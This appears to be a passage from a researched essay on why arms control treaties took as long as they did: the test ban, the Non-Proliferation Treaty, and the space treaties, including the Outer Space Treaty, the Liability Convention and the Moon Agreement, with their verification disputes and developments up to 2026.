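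The column for the Cuban crisis therefore represents everything that had changed since 1962. The narrower scope and the changed politics were probably both necessary. The delegations also had a head start, because the United States and Britain had presented a complete draft of a partial ban the previous August.

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests then became routine. With the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests gone, the public had much less reason to press for a complete ban.

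### Twenty years of preparation

The next serious attempt began in 1976, when the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, then the negotiating body in Geneva, acted on a Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, mostly government seismologists, were to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that could support a test ban, but they had no authority to negotiate one. They ran three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from January 1995. In the last, stations around the world sent data to a centre near Washington, which published lists of the events the stations recorded.

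The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union resumed test ban talks in October 1977, outside the Geneva committee. The United States mainly wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the American arms control agency, told President Jimmy Carter in a July 1978 document published by the National Security Archive that a comprehensive ban was "a central element" of that effort.

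These talks got past the old dispute over inspection quotas. The three agreed that any party could request an inspection and the other side could refuse if it gave its reasons. The Soviet Union also accepted tamper-resistant seismic stations on its territory and a halt to the nuclear explosions it used for civil engineering. But the talks did not produce a treaty. Moscow wanted ten stations on British territory as well, and Britain offered one. American weapons laboratories and military leaders opposed a permanent ban, and Carter's government reduced its proposal to three years. The talks lost momentum after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and ended in November 1980. Ronald Reagan's administration decided in 1982 not to resume them.

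This failure is strong evidence that seismology was not always the main obstacle. The dispute over verification had narrowed considerably, but the governments still disagreed about whether to stop testing.

In 1988 six states, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed amending the partial ban to cover underground tests. The treaty provided for an amendment conference if a third of its parties asked for one, and the conference met in January 1991. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States made clear that it would block this one.

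The end of the Cold War changed the nuclear powers' position on testing. The Soviet Union suspended testing in 1991, and France and the United States did so in 1992. On 10 August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament decided to negotiate a comprehensive ban, and in January 1994 its committee began work with a full mandate. In 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely, they also set a deadline of 1996 for completing the test ban treaty.

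The three original powers or the Conference were negotiating a test ban for roughly ten and a half of the 42 years between Nehru's call and the 1996 vote. They negotiated from October 1958 to July 1963, from October 1977 to November 1980, and from January 1994 to September 1996. The rest of the time, governments debated or studied the subject but were not drafting a ban together.

### What the scientists saved and what they left open

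Scientists had already run two large trials of a worldwide monitoring network when negotiations began in 1994, so delegates did not have to start by arguing about whether one could work. The scientists began a third trial during the talks. The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Arms Control Association, and 80 more stations that look for radioactive particles. It also has sensors for sound waves in the air and the oceans. The total of 170 seismic stations happens to match the lower figure the experts proposed in 1958, but automatic instruments and modern communications had replaced the large international staff, and the host countries run the stations. Bennett argues that technical work of this kind has to be finished before a political opening appears, and the test ban supports his argument.

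Negotiators also had to settle how small an explosion to prohibit. The nuclear powers at first wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests of various sizes, some too small for a distant seismograph to detect reliably. In August 1995 France and then the United States backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. China insisted on an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996. The final text, published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the treaty's operation, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

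Governments also argued about inspections again, this time over how to approve them. The treaty sets no annual quota. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, while China wanted a majority to approve each one. The compromise requires 30 of the council's 51 members to vote in favour. Better seismographs could reduce the number of doubtful events, but governments still had to decide how much to trust the people who would investigate the rest.

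By the spring of 1996 the draft still contained hundreds of disputed passages in brackets. With the deadline close, the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed his own text without brackets in May and revised it in June.

India, which had been the first country to ask for a halt to testing, refused to accept the 1996 treaty. It objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for disarmament and left them free to improve their weapons in laboratories. It also objected to the rule for entry into force, which required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India. Indian diplomats saw this as an attempt to force their government to join. India was also keeping open its option to build nuclear weapons, and it tested several in 1998, so it is hard to tell how much its objections reflected principle and how much national interest.

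In August, India's objection blocked the text under the Conference's consensus rule and prevented the Conference from sending it to the General Assembly as its own work. Belgium therefore had the text circulated as a national document, and Australia put it before the Assembly, where India could not block it alone. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. This route took about three weeks. India did not join the treaty, which is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

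### Where the norm stands in 2026

The ban has had more effect than its legal status suggests. States have carried out over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any tests, and North Korea's most recent known test was in September 2017. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the monitoring network.

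Political support for the norm against nuclear testing has weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, which has signed but never ratified it. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

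In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 and muffled it to hide it from seismographs. China denied this. The head of the treaty's organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but some explosions are too small for it to identify reliably. Negotiators included on-site inspections for such disputes, but nobody can order one until the treaty enters into force.

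## Why did the Non-Proliferation Treaty take ten years from first proposal?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 9 years 8 months from Ireland's draft resolution to the General Assembly's vote. No government put forward a treaty text devoted to non-proliferation until nearly seven years had passed. Disputes over inspection, which had helped defeat the first plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, also arose again in the negotiations.

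### Control first or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's negotiator, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own, manage or inspect every nuclear plant. Once it was established, states would stop making bombs and destroy the ones they had. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, while a committee worked out how to check that they had done so.

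*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the order of steps in the American proposal to an argument inside the government. The technical advisers who drafted the plan left out a timetable because they thought it would imply distrust of the Soviet Union. The committee above them made them add one. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger.

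The plan therefore began with a survey of the world's uranium and other raw materials, and left the dates for handing over American plants to later talks. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory early in return for American disarmament at an unspecified date. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, records that American officials disagreed about abolishing the veto on punishments but never considered changing the order of these steps.

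In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it refused to have inspectors stationed permanently on its territory and proposed very little to detect hidden plants. The talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

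A different sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

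The Non-Proliferation Treaty eventually adopted something close to the American order of inspection before disarmament. States without nuclear weapons accept inspection, and states with them promise to negotiate about disarmament. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, so it only had to promise to negotiate and did not have to accept inspection.

### Three Irish resolutions

Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, wanted something smaller than the Baruch Plan. According to *The Aiken factor* (O'Driscoll, 2024), he saw that disarmament was deadlocked and looked for a realistic first step. If the nuclear powers would not give up their weapons, other states could still agree not to acquire any. Documents described in the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* show that American diplomats initially opposed the idea. In 1958, most delegations were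 more worried about fallout from nuclear tests.

The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in November 1959 and asked a new ten-nation disarmament committee to consider it. The committee met from March to June 1960 and never discussed it. A second resolution, in December 1960, called for voluntary restraint until governments could negotiate a permanent agreement.

Ireland's third resolution, on 4 December 1961, called for a treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it unanimously. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by a member of the Irish delegation, explains how Ireland won this support. Irish diplomats showed the draft to both sides well before the session. To please the Soviet Union, they moved the mention of inspection into the preamble. They asked the nuclear powers not to relinquish "control" of their weapons,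 which allowed the United States to keep bombs in allied countries as long as Americans controlled them. France still would not vote for the text, so the Irish arranged for Peru's delegate to suggest approving it without a vote.

In the same session, Sweden proposed a resolution asking on what terms states without nuclear weapons would refuse to host other countries' weapons. Twelve states voted against it in committee, and ten of them were members of NATO, the Western military alliance. The Irish resolution passed unanimously partly because it avoided this disagreement.

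Aiken had suggested that experts from the nuclear powers draft the treaty and then submit it to everyone else. The American and Soviet governments preferred to handle it within their talks on general disarmament. Both included non-proliferation clauses in the draft disarmament treaties they submitted in spring 1962, and for the next two years the Eighteen Nation Committee discussed non-proliferation only as part of general disarmament.

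### A NATO fleet and West Germany

In December 1960 the United States proposed a multilateral force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that NATO members would own and crew together. American officials hoped it would give West Germany a larger share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but the Soviet Union and its allies saw a share in the fleet as a step towards a West German bomb. Ronan reports that a Polish delegate warned in 1961 that arming West Germany could set off a "chain reaction" among its neighbours.

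The United States submitted the first draft treaty devoted only to non-proliferation on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own on 24 September. The American draft would have allowed a joint fleet as long as no additional state or organisation gained the independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft banned giving nuclear weapons to any alliance.

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had settled the wording in private talks. It barred the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including an alliance. That ended the plan for a jointly owned fleet, although President Lyndon Johnson had already stopped pressing it on his allies in December 1964. In return, the Soviet Union stopped demanding a text that would interfere with American weapons stationed in Europe under American control.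 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany could help plan the use of weapons it did not own.

### What China's test changed

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, almost six years after Ireland submitted its draft resolution. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, then urged President Johnson to treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a much higher priority. The first American draft treaty came ten months after the Chinese test.

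The Chinese test explains only part of the change. Khrushchev fell from power two days before it, and a British election the day before it brought in a Labour government that disliked the joint fleet. India had asked the General Assembly to put non-proliferation on its agenda on 10 October, before the test, although American officials had already said publicly that one was near. The Assembly did not consider India's item that session, when a quarrel over unpaid peacekeeping bills prevented nearly all voting. The UN Disarmament Commission, to which every member belonged, took up the subject instead and in June 1965 recommended giving a treaty special attention.

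China's first nuclear test probably made Washington and Moscow more willing to separate non-proliferation from general disarmament, because it showed that the number of nuclear powers would keep growing while they argued. It also made agreement with India harder. India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and now wanted protection against a nuclear-armed neighbour before it gave up its own option to build a bomb. The treaty then defined a nuclear power as a state that had exploded a device before 1967, which permanently included China and excluded India.

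### Who would inspect Western Europe

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, but they left article III, on safeguards, blank. They had not found a formula that both could accept, according to *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the United Nations' yearbook chapter for 1967.

The difficulty was Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Its members were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and it already had its own inspectors. The Soviet Union did not trust West Germany's allies to inspect West Germany. The Euratom governments did not want the IAEA to replace their system, and they worried that outside inspectors would learn commercial secrets.

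In January 1968 the superpowers filled the gap with a clause that lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group. The negotiators finished the treaty sooner by postponing the hardest part of the safeguards dispute, which was how the IAEA and Euratom would divide inspections. The two organizations signed an agreement on that in 1973, and it took effect in 1977.

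### What states without weapons asked for

The other members of the Eighteen Nation Committee welcomed the identical drafts, but only Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported the text without reservations. Most of the others wanted something in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons.

| Demand | Who made it in 1967 | What the treaty gave |
|---|---|---|
| A binding commitment to disarm | Mexico, Romania, Brazil, India | Article VI, a duty to negotiate "in good faith", with no deadline |
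| Firmer rights to peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico | Article IV, which confirms the right and asks parties to share equipment and knowledge |
| The right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Brazil, India | Refused; article V promises cheap access to explosions carried out by nuclear powers |
| Security guarantees | Egypt, Romania, Nigeria, India | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |
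| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civil plants | Sweden | Nothing in the treaty; a voluntary American offer in December 1967 |
| A limited term | Italy | 25 years, then a decision on extension |

The superpowers met the demands on peaceful energy more fully than those on disarmament. At Mexico's request, they moved their statement of intent on disarmament from the preamble into the body of the treaty. Romania wanted specific measures to stop producing nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, and India also wanted production to stop, but Article VI requires neither an end to production nor the destruction of stocks. Romania had also asked the nuclear powers never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that gave them up. The Security Council resolution, adopted a week after the Assembly's vote, dealt instead with help for a victim of nuclear attack.

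The superpowers submitted a joint draft on 11 March 1968. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, it went to the General Assembly without the Eighteen Nation Committee's full endorsement. Other states won more changes in New York. The UN General Assembly's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a committee report, shows that the resolution's sponsors first proposed to "endorse" the treaty and later only to "commend" it. They also added a paragraph on every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. On 31 May the superpowers revised the treaty text itself, and more than a dozen governments, including Mexico and Nigeria, then became sponsors.

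On 12 June, 95 states voted for the treaty and only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. Another 21 abstained, including France, India, Brazil, Argentina and Spain, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Several of these countries had reasons to keep their nuclear options open. India had failed to obtain an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions in 1967, and in 1974 it exploded a device that it called peaceful.

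### How much time did each obstacle cost?

The low estimates below count only the months in which an obstacle was clearly among the main unsettled issues. The high estimates add earlier or later periods when it may also have held up the treaty. The periods for different obstacles overlap, so neither column adds up to the total.

| Obstacle | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the Assembly to call for an agreement | 1 y 1 m (to November 1959) | 3 y 2 m (to December 1961) |
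| The link to general disarmament | none, if the NATO dispute would have blocked a treaty anyway | 3 y 6 m (December 1961 to June 1965) |
| The NATO fleet and West Germany | 1 y 3 m (September 1965 to December 1966) | 5 y (December 1961 to December 1966) |
| Safeguards and Euratom | 5 m (August 1967 to January 1968) | 1 y 1 m (December 1966 to January 1968) |
| Demands of states without weapons | 5 m (January to June 1968) | 10 m (August 1967 to June 1968) |

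These figures support the view that the main cause of delay was the time Washington and Moscow took to agree. No text existed until the superpowers wrote one, and once they had a complete draft, the Assembly approved it within five months. Even on the high estimate, the demands of other states accounted for less than a tenth of the time since Ireland's proposal. When Aiken proposed that the nuclear powers draft the treaty, he also expected them to determine how quickly it progressed.

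However, much of what divided the superpowers concerned states without nuclear weapons. They fought over the fleet because of West Germany and over safeguards because of Euratom. Besides negotiating with the Soviet Union, the United States had to consult its allies, and in 1967 it assured them that a future united European state could inherit French or British weapons. If these disputes count as part of the bargain with states that were giving up the bomb, that bargain took up most of the 2 years and 10 months of negotiation.

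Allies of a superpower could delay the treaty in a way that non-aligned states could not. West Germany's consent mattered to Washington because a treaty without West Germany would have missed its main purpose, and Moscow wanted West Germany bound for the same reason. India and Brazil could ask for changes, but a majority in the UN General Assembly could go ahead without them. An explanation based on the superpowers accounts for the pace better if it includes their allies, while the concessions to other states explain more about how many governments joined.

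The figures are also little help in estimating how long a fairer bargain would have taken. A commitment to disarm by a set date might have satisfied India, or it might have made the treaty unacceptable to both superpowers. The negotiators saved time by not setting a deadline for disarmament, which the parties have argued about ever since.

### The 25-year term and the bargain today

The identical drafts of August 1967 would have bound states indefinitely. Italy proposed a fixed term instead, with automatic renewal for any party that did not give notice. In January 1968 the superpowers added a different provision, under which a conference would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A hesitant government could sign knowing that the parties would later reconsider the treaty's duration together.

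When the treaty's initial term ended in 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons gave up the power to let the treaty lapse, but they obtained disarmament goals, including the 1996 deadline for the test ban, as well as stronger five-yearly reviews and a resolution on the Middle East.

In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran, and the record of the closing session largely supports him. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the last draft and blamed Iran for preventing its adoption. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the bargain over disarmament has collapsed.

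According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), an early draft of the conference's final document stated that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The last draft dropped this and criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals. Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the last draft very modest, although it would have reaffirmed what the parties agreed in 1995. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if they neglected their own.

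## Why did space treaties come quickly at first and then stop?

In 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in only six months, while they were still arguing over who might share nuclear weapons in Europe. The later treaties on liability and on the Moon each took eight years or more, and states have never opened negotiations on a treaty against weapons in space. The two superpowers and the UN space committee were central to all three finished treaties, so the pace probably depended mostly on what governments were trying to settle and how much they had settled beforehand.

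### What states had agreed by 1963

In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that no country put weapons of mass destruction into orbit, on condition that the UN verify every launch. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, uses declassified papers to show how President Kennedy dropped that condition. In 1962 a secret committee of officials unanimously advised Kennedy against any ban, because the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The officials also feared that foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, whose operator, the National Reconnaissance Office, was itself a state secret.

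Kennedy overruled them and asked what the United States could detect with its own systems. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, that Moscow had been very wary of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on it. The Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban, and on 17 October the General Assembly approved by acclamation resolution 1884, which called on states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space.

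The idea had stalled for three years while the United States demanded inspection, and the resolution passed about a month after Garthoff's conversation. Washington gave up little with this concession. According to a paper released by the NRO, the resolution restated a policy that the Pentagon had announced in September 1962.

On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted its Declaration of Legal Principles. Space was to be free for all states to explore, and no state could claim sovereignty there. States would answer for their companies' activities in space, pay for damage and return stranded astronauts. The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, later claimed that drafting of a binding treaty could have begun in 1963 if the United States had not opposed it. He said this during a dispute over credit for the treaty, but his government had proposed a draft declaration in June 1962. The Outer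 Space Treaty took four and a half years, counting from that proposal.

### From two drafts to one treaty

By 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union both expected to land people on the Moon soon, and on 7 May President Johnson called for rules before the first landing. Four days later Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the UN, visited the Soviet mission to go through twelve points that the United States wanted in a treaty. The two governments submitted drafts on the same day, 16 June. The Soviet government at first wanted to wait for the General Assembly's autumn session, then changed its mind overnight and offered to meet earlier than the Americans had suggested.

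*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) gives the fullest account of what followed. Both writers were NASA lawyers, so they describe the American reasoning in more detail than the Soviet. The legal subcommittee of the UN space committee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and agreed on nine articles, some after a few minutes of debate. India's delegate traced eight of them to the 1963 declaration and one to resolution 1884 of the same year (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting*, 1966). They became the first nine of the treaty's seventeen articles.

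The disputes concerned matters on which the 1963 texts offered little or no agreed wording.

| Point | United States, summer 1966 | Soviet Union, summer 1966 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Open "at all times" | Open on a basis of reciprocity, at an agreed time | Open on a basis of reciprocity, with reasonable advance notice |
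| Reports on activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | "To the greatest extent feasible and practicable" |
| Tracking stations on Earth | No provision | A country that hosts one state's station must offer others the same | The host considers all requests equally, but may refuse |
| Military equipment on the Moon | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Banned | Allowed for peaceful exploration |
| Settling disputes | International Court of Justice | Consultation | No provision |

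The United States gave way on scope in the first days, after several friendly and non-aligned delegations sided with the Soviet Union. The argument over visits to stations took longer because nobody could say what "reciprocity" meant. Countries without a space programme feared that a state with no station of its own would have no right to visit anyone else's. The Americans accepted the word on the understanding that it only allowed a state to refuse visitors from a country that had refused visitors from that state. In September they also dropped "at all times" and added a duty to give notice, so that a visit would not endanger astronauts. They borrowed a softer phrase on reporting from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

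A dispute over tracking stations nearly prevented the treaty. Countries that launch satellites need stations around the world to track them. The United States had agreements with 23 countries, according to Morozov, and the Soviet Union wanted the same access to those countries' territory. Goldberg objected that this would reward a state that offered nothing in return, because only countries that had already hosted tracking for one state would have to host it for others. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966) shows that Australia, Brazil, Japan and eight other states also rejected the proposal. The Soviet delegation refused to settle the articles on visits and reporting until it had an answer on tracking, and the session ended on 16 September with the question unresolved.

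The two governments settled the matter in private that autumn. The treaty requires a host country to consider requests "on a basis of equality", but leaves the decision to an agreement between the host and the requesting state, which was essentially the American position. The Soviet Union conceded on tracking after the United States had conceded on visits and reporting. This looks like a trade, though Dembling and Arons found little published about how the two sides reached it.

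Delegates also saved time by leaving questions unresolved. Neither side pressed for a way to settle disputes, because they had already failed to agree on one in talks about liability. On 30 November Goldberg still listed the definition of outer space among the open problems, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the treaty adopted nineteen days later does not say where space begins. The treaty reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, but in orbit it bans only weapons of mass destruction. India, Japan, Brazil and others wanted orbit reserved for peaceful purposes too. Both superpowers already had military satellites there, and Morozov said that states could take up the question later.

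### Why give up nuclear weapons in orbit?

One reason early space treaties came quickly is that nuclear weapons in orbit were poor weapons. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), a secret American study reproduced by the Office of the Historian, estimated that the Soviet Union could put one nuclear-armed satellite into orbit for about $50 million, but that a few such satellites would have "negligible military value". Missiles launched from the ground could deliver similar warheads more accurately and reliably. Keeping five to ten weapons in orbit would cost about $1 billion to set up and another $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, which was 8 to 17 per cent of estimated Soviet spending on all long-range attack forces. Half the warheads would still land more than 9 to 19 kilometres from their targets.

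The analysts did see political value in a bomb that seemed to hang over everyone's head. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, this was the problem the Kennedy administration wanted to prevent. A nuclear explosion in space could also harm the country that caused it. Porteous writes that an American explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, before the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended such tests, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

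Both sides kept the weapons they found more useful. The ban did not cover missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. The Soviet Union also developed a system that would put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The Space Review, an online magazine, quotes the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, as saying that the treaty's wording was meant for weapons that circle the Earth many times and did not cover this system.

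The small number of space powers also helped. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and, since November 1965, France had launched satellites on their own rockets. But having two main negotiators does not explain the speed by itself. Washington and Moscow also wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which went much more slowly because of disputes such as who would inspect West Germany. In space, by contrast, both preferred to have no inspectors near their satellites.

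An unverified ban on orbital weapons was also less risky than an unverified test ban. American analysts expected to see Soviet trials at least a year or two before an accurate orbital weapon was ready, and cheating with one or two crude satellites would have gained Moscow little. The weapon's low value therefore probably mattered most, because it also made the lack of inspection tolerable.

### Liability: eight years on who pays

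The Outer Space Treaty makes a state that launches an object "internationally liable" for the damage it causes. In 1966, India asked whether this applied even when the state was not at fault. Other delegations replied that the subcommittee was working on a separate liability treaty and would settle such questions there. The negotiators of that treaty, the Liability Convention, could not defer these questions to a later one.

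By 1963, India and Belgium had added their own papers on liability to the American proposal. The General Assembly then asked for an agreement in seven resolutions between 1963 and 1970, which are listed in the UN committee's report on the final text. The delay was partly due to the legal subcommittee meeting for only a few weeks in most years and giving priority over liability to the Outer Space Treaty in 1966 and an agreement on rescuing astronauts in 1967.

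In *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, Meeker and Gaither (1965) blamed the lack of progress that autumn on Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War. The war doesn't explain the whole delay well, because it was still escalating in 1966 when the same two governments finished the Outer Space Treaty. Dembling and Arons also thought the liability talks had made considerable progress by October 1965.

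Three questions about money held up the convention. The first was how much a victim could claim and whether to set a ceiling. The second was which law would determine the amount. Many governments wanted the law of the place where the damage occurred, but the Soviet Union and its allies did not want foreign law to set the sum they owed. The third was whether an outside body could order a state to pay, which the Soviet Union refused to accept.

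The 1971 text sets no limit on compensation. A launching state pays for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if it was not at fault, but pays for damage in space only if it was at fault. Compensation is determined under "international law and the principles of justice and equity" rather than either side's national law, and should restore the victim to its position before the accident. If the two governments cannot agree, either can ask for a claims commission with one member from each side and a neutral chair. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be; otherwise it is a recommendation.

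In December 1970 the Assembly had asked for full compensation and "effective procedures" for claims. The convention came closer to providing full compensation than effective procedures, and Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstained when the Assembly adopted it. Canada was the first country to need the convention, after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. The two countries negotiated the settlement without setting up a commission, so the procedure that had taken so long to agree remained untested.

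### The Moon Agreement and its resources

The Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon but leaves unclear whether a state or a company may dig up minerals there and keep them. The Moon Agreement was meant to settle that question. Delegates agreed on most of its other provisions fairly early in the 1970s, then spent years negotiating over resources.

Developing countries wanted the Moon's resources declared the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase the General Assembly had applied to the deep seabed in 1970. They expected it to give them a share of the benefits even if they could not fly there themselves. The Soviet Union resisted the phrase until 1979. The final text includes it and commits the parties to set up an international system to manage mining and share the benefits fairly, but only when mining is about to become feasible. The same kind of postponement had sped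 up the Outer Space Treaty, and it got the Moon Agreement through the Assembly without a vote.

Few governments joined the Moon Agreement. In the United States, campaigners for human settlement in space told senators that its promised system for governing mining would discourage investment. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed. The agreement needed only five ratifications, yet it took more than four and a half years to get them. It had 17 parties after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, while the Outer Space Treaty has more than 110. The United States has since promoted the Artemis Accords of 2020, a set of non-binding principles under which mining does not count as appropriation. More than 50 countries have signed them.

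The Moon Agreement shows that governments may not ratify a text even after agreeing to it by consensus. The superpowers wrote the main rules in 1966 and wanted to be bound by them, but by 1979 they were accepting a text that other states wanted more than they did.

### Why talks on weapons in space have not become negotiations

In August 1981 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to discuss a treaty against stationing weapons of any kind in space, the question Morozov had put off. The Assembly has debated "the prevention of an arms race in outer space" every year since. The Conference on Disarmament had a committee on this from 1985 to 1994, but Western governments never agreed to let it negotiate. Around 2000 China would not start talks on fissile material unless the Conference also took up space weapons, and the United States refused to negotiate on space. Because the Conference decides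 by consensus, each could block the talks the other wanted.

Russia and China submitted a full draft treaty in February 2008 and a revised one in June 2014. It would ban placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. It would not ban building or testing ground-based missiles that can hit satellites, the weapons states were actually firing. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The United States shot down one of its own failing satellites nine days after the draft appeared. Washington objected that the draft left out these missiles and had no verification system. The revision still left verification to a possible later protocol.

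Both objections are serious, though they also suited a government that did not want a treaty. *Deterrence as the MacGuffin* (2020) argues that the United States combined deterrence with arms control for nuclear weapons but has relied on deterrence alone in space.

Space weapons are hard to define. A satellite that can approach another one to repair or refuel it can also disable it, so a definition based on what a device can do would cover many useful machines. The Russian and Chinese draft covers devices specially made or converted to cause harm, but that depends on the maker's purpose, which an inspector cannot see. In 1963 states only had to agree on whether an object carried a nuclear weapon, and they did not try to check.

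Porteous believes that technology has removed the old obstacles to verification, at least for nuclear weapons. She notes that satellites can now inspect each other in orbit, and proposes common rules for approaching other satellites, limits on what the sensors may reveal, and advance notice of nuclear payloads. She also says that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances, but gives no figures. The radiation from a warhead falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles, so an inspecting satellite would have to come close. Even then, a radiation detector could not identify a laser or a satellite built to ram others.

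Anti-satellite weapons are also far more useful now than a bomb in orbit was in 1963, because armed forces depend on satellites for navigation, communications and targeting. *Avoiding an Arms Race in Outer Space (2018)* describes rapid growth in anti-satellite work by the three leading space powers, with other countries following. India destroyed a satellite in March 2019. A treaty today would have to restrain at least four states that have tested such weapons and value them.

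Since then, Western governments have mostly turned to voluntary rules about behaviour. In April 2022, five months after a Russian missile test created another cloud of debris, the United States promised not to conduct such destructive tests. That December the General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China, which voted against, say that voluntary norms distract from a binding treaty. The United States and its allies say that states can agree on norms now and check whether they are followed. The rule against destructive tests avoids the problems of definition and verification, because anyone with a good radar can see a satellite break apart, and it lets states keep the missiles.

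Even the 1963 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is now disputed. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which President Vladimir Putin denied. That April, the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia then proposed a resolution against all weapons in space, which failed in May with seven votes for and seven against.

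By then the Assembly had created two rival working groups, a British-backed one on norms and a Russian-backed one on a treaty. At the end of 2024 it merged them into one group, which began work in 2025 and is due to finish in 2028. The group can discuss norms and the possible contents of a treaty, but it has no mandate to negotiate one.

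## Why were chemical weapons banned twenty years after biological weapons?

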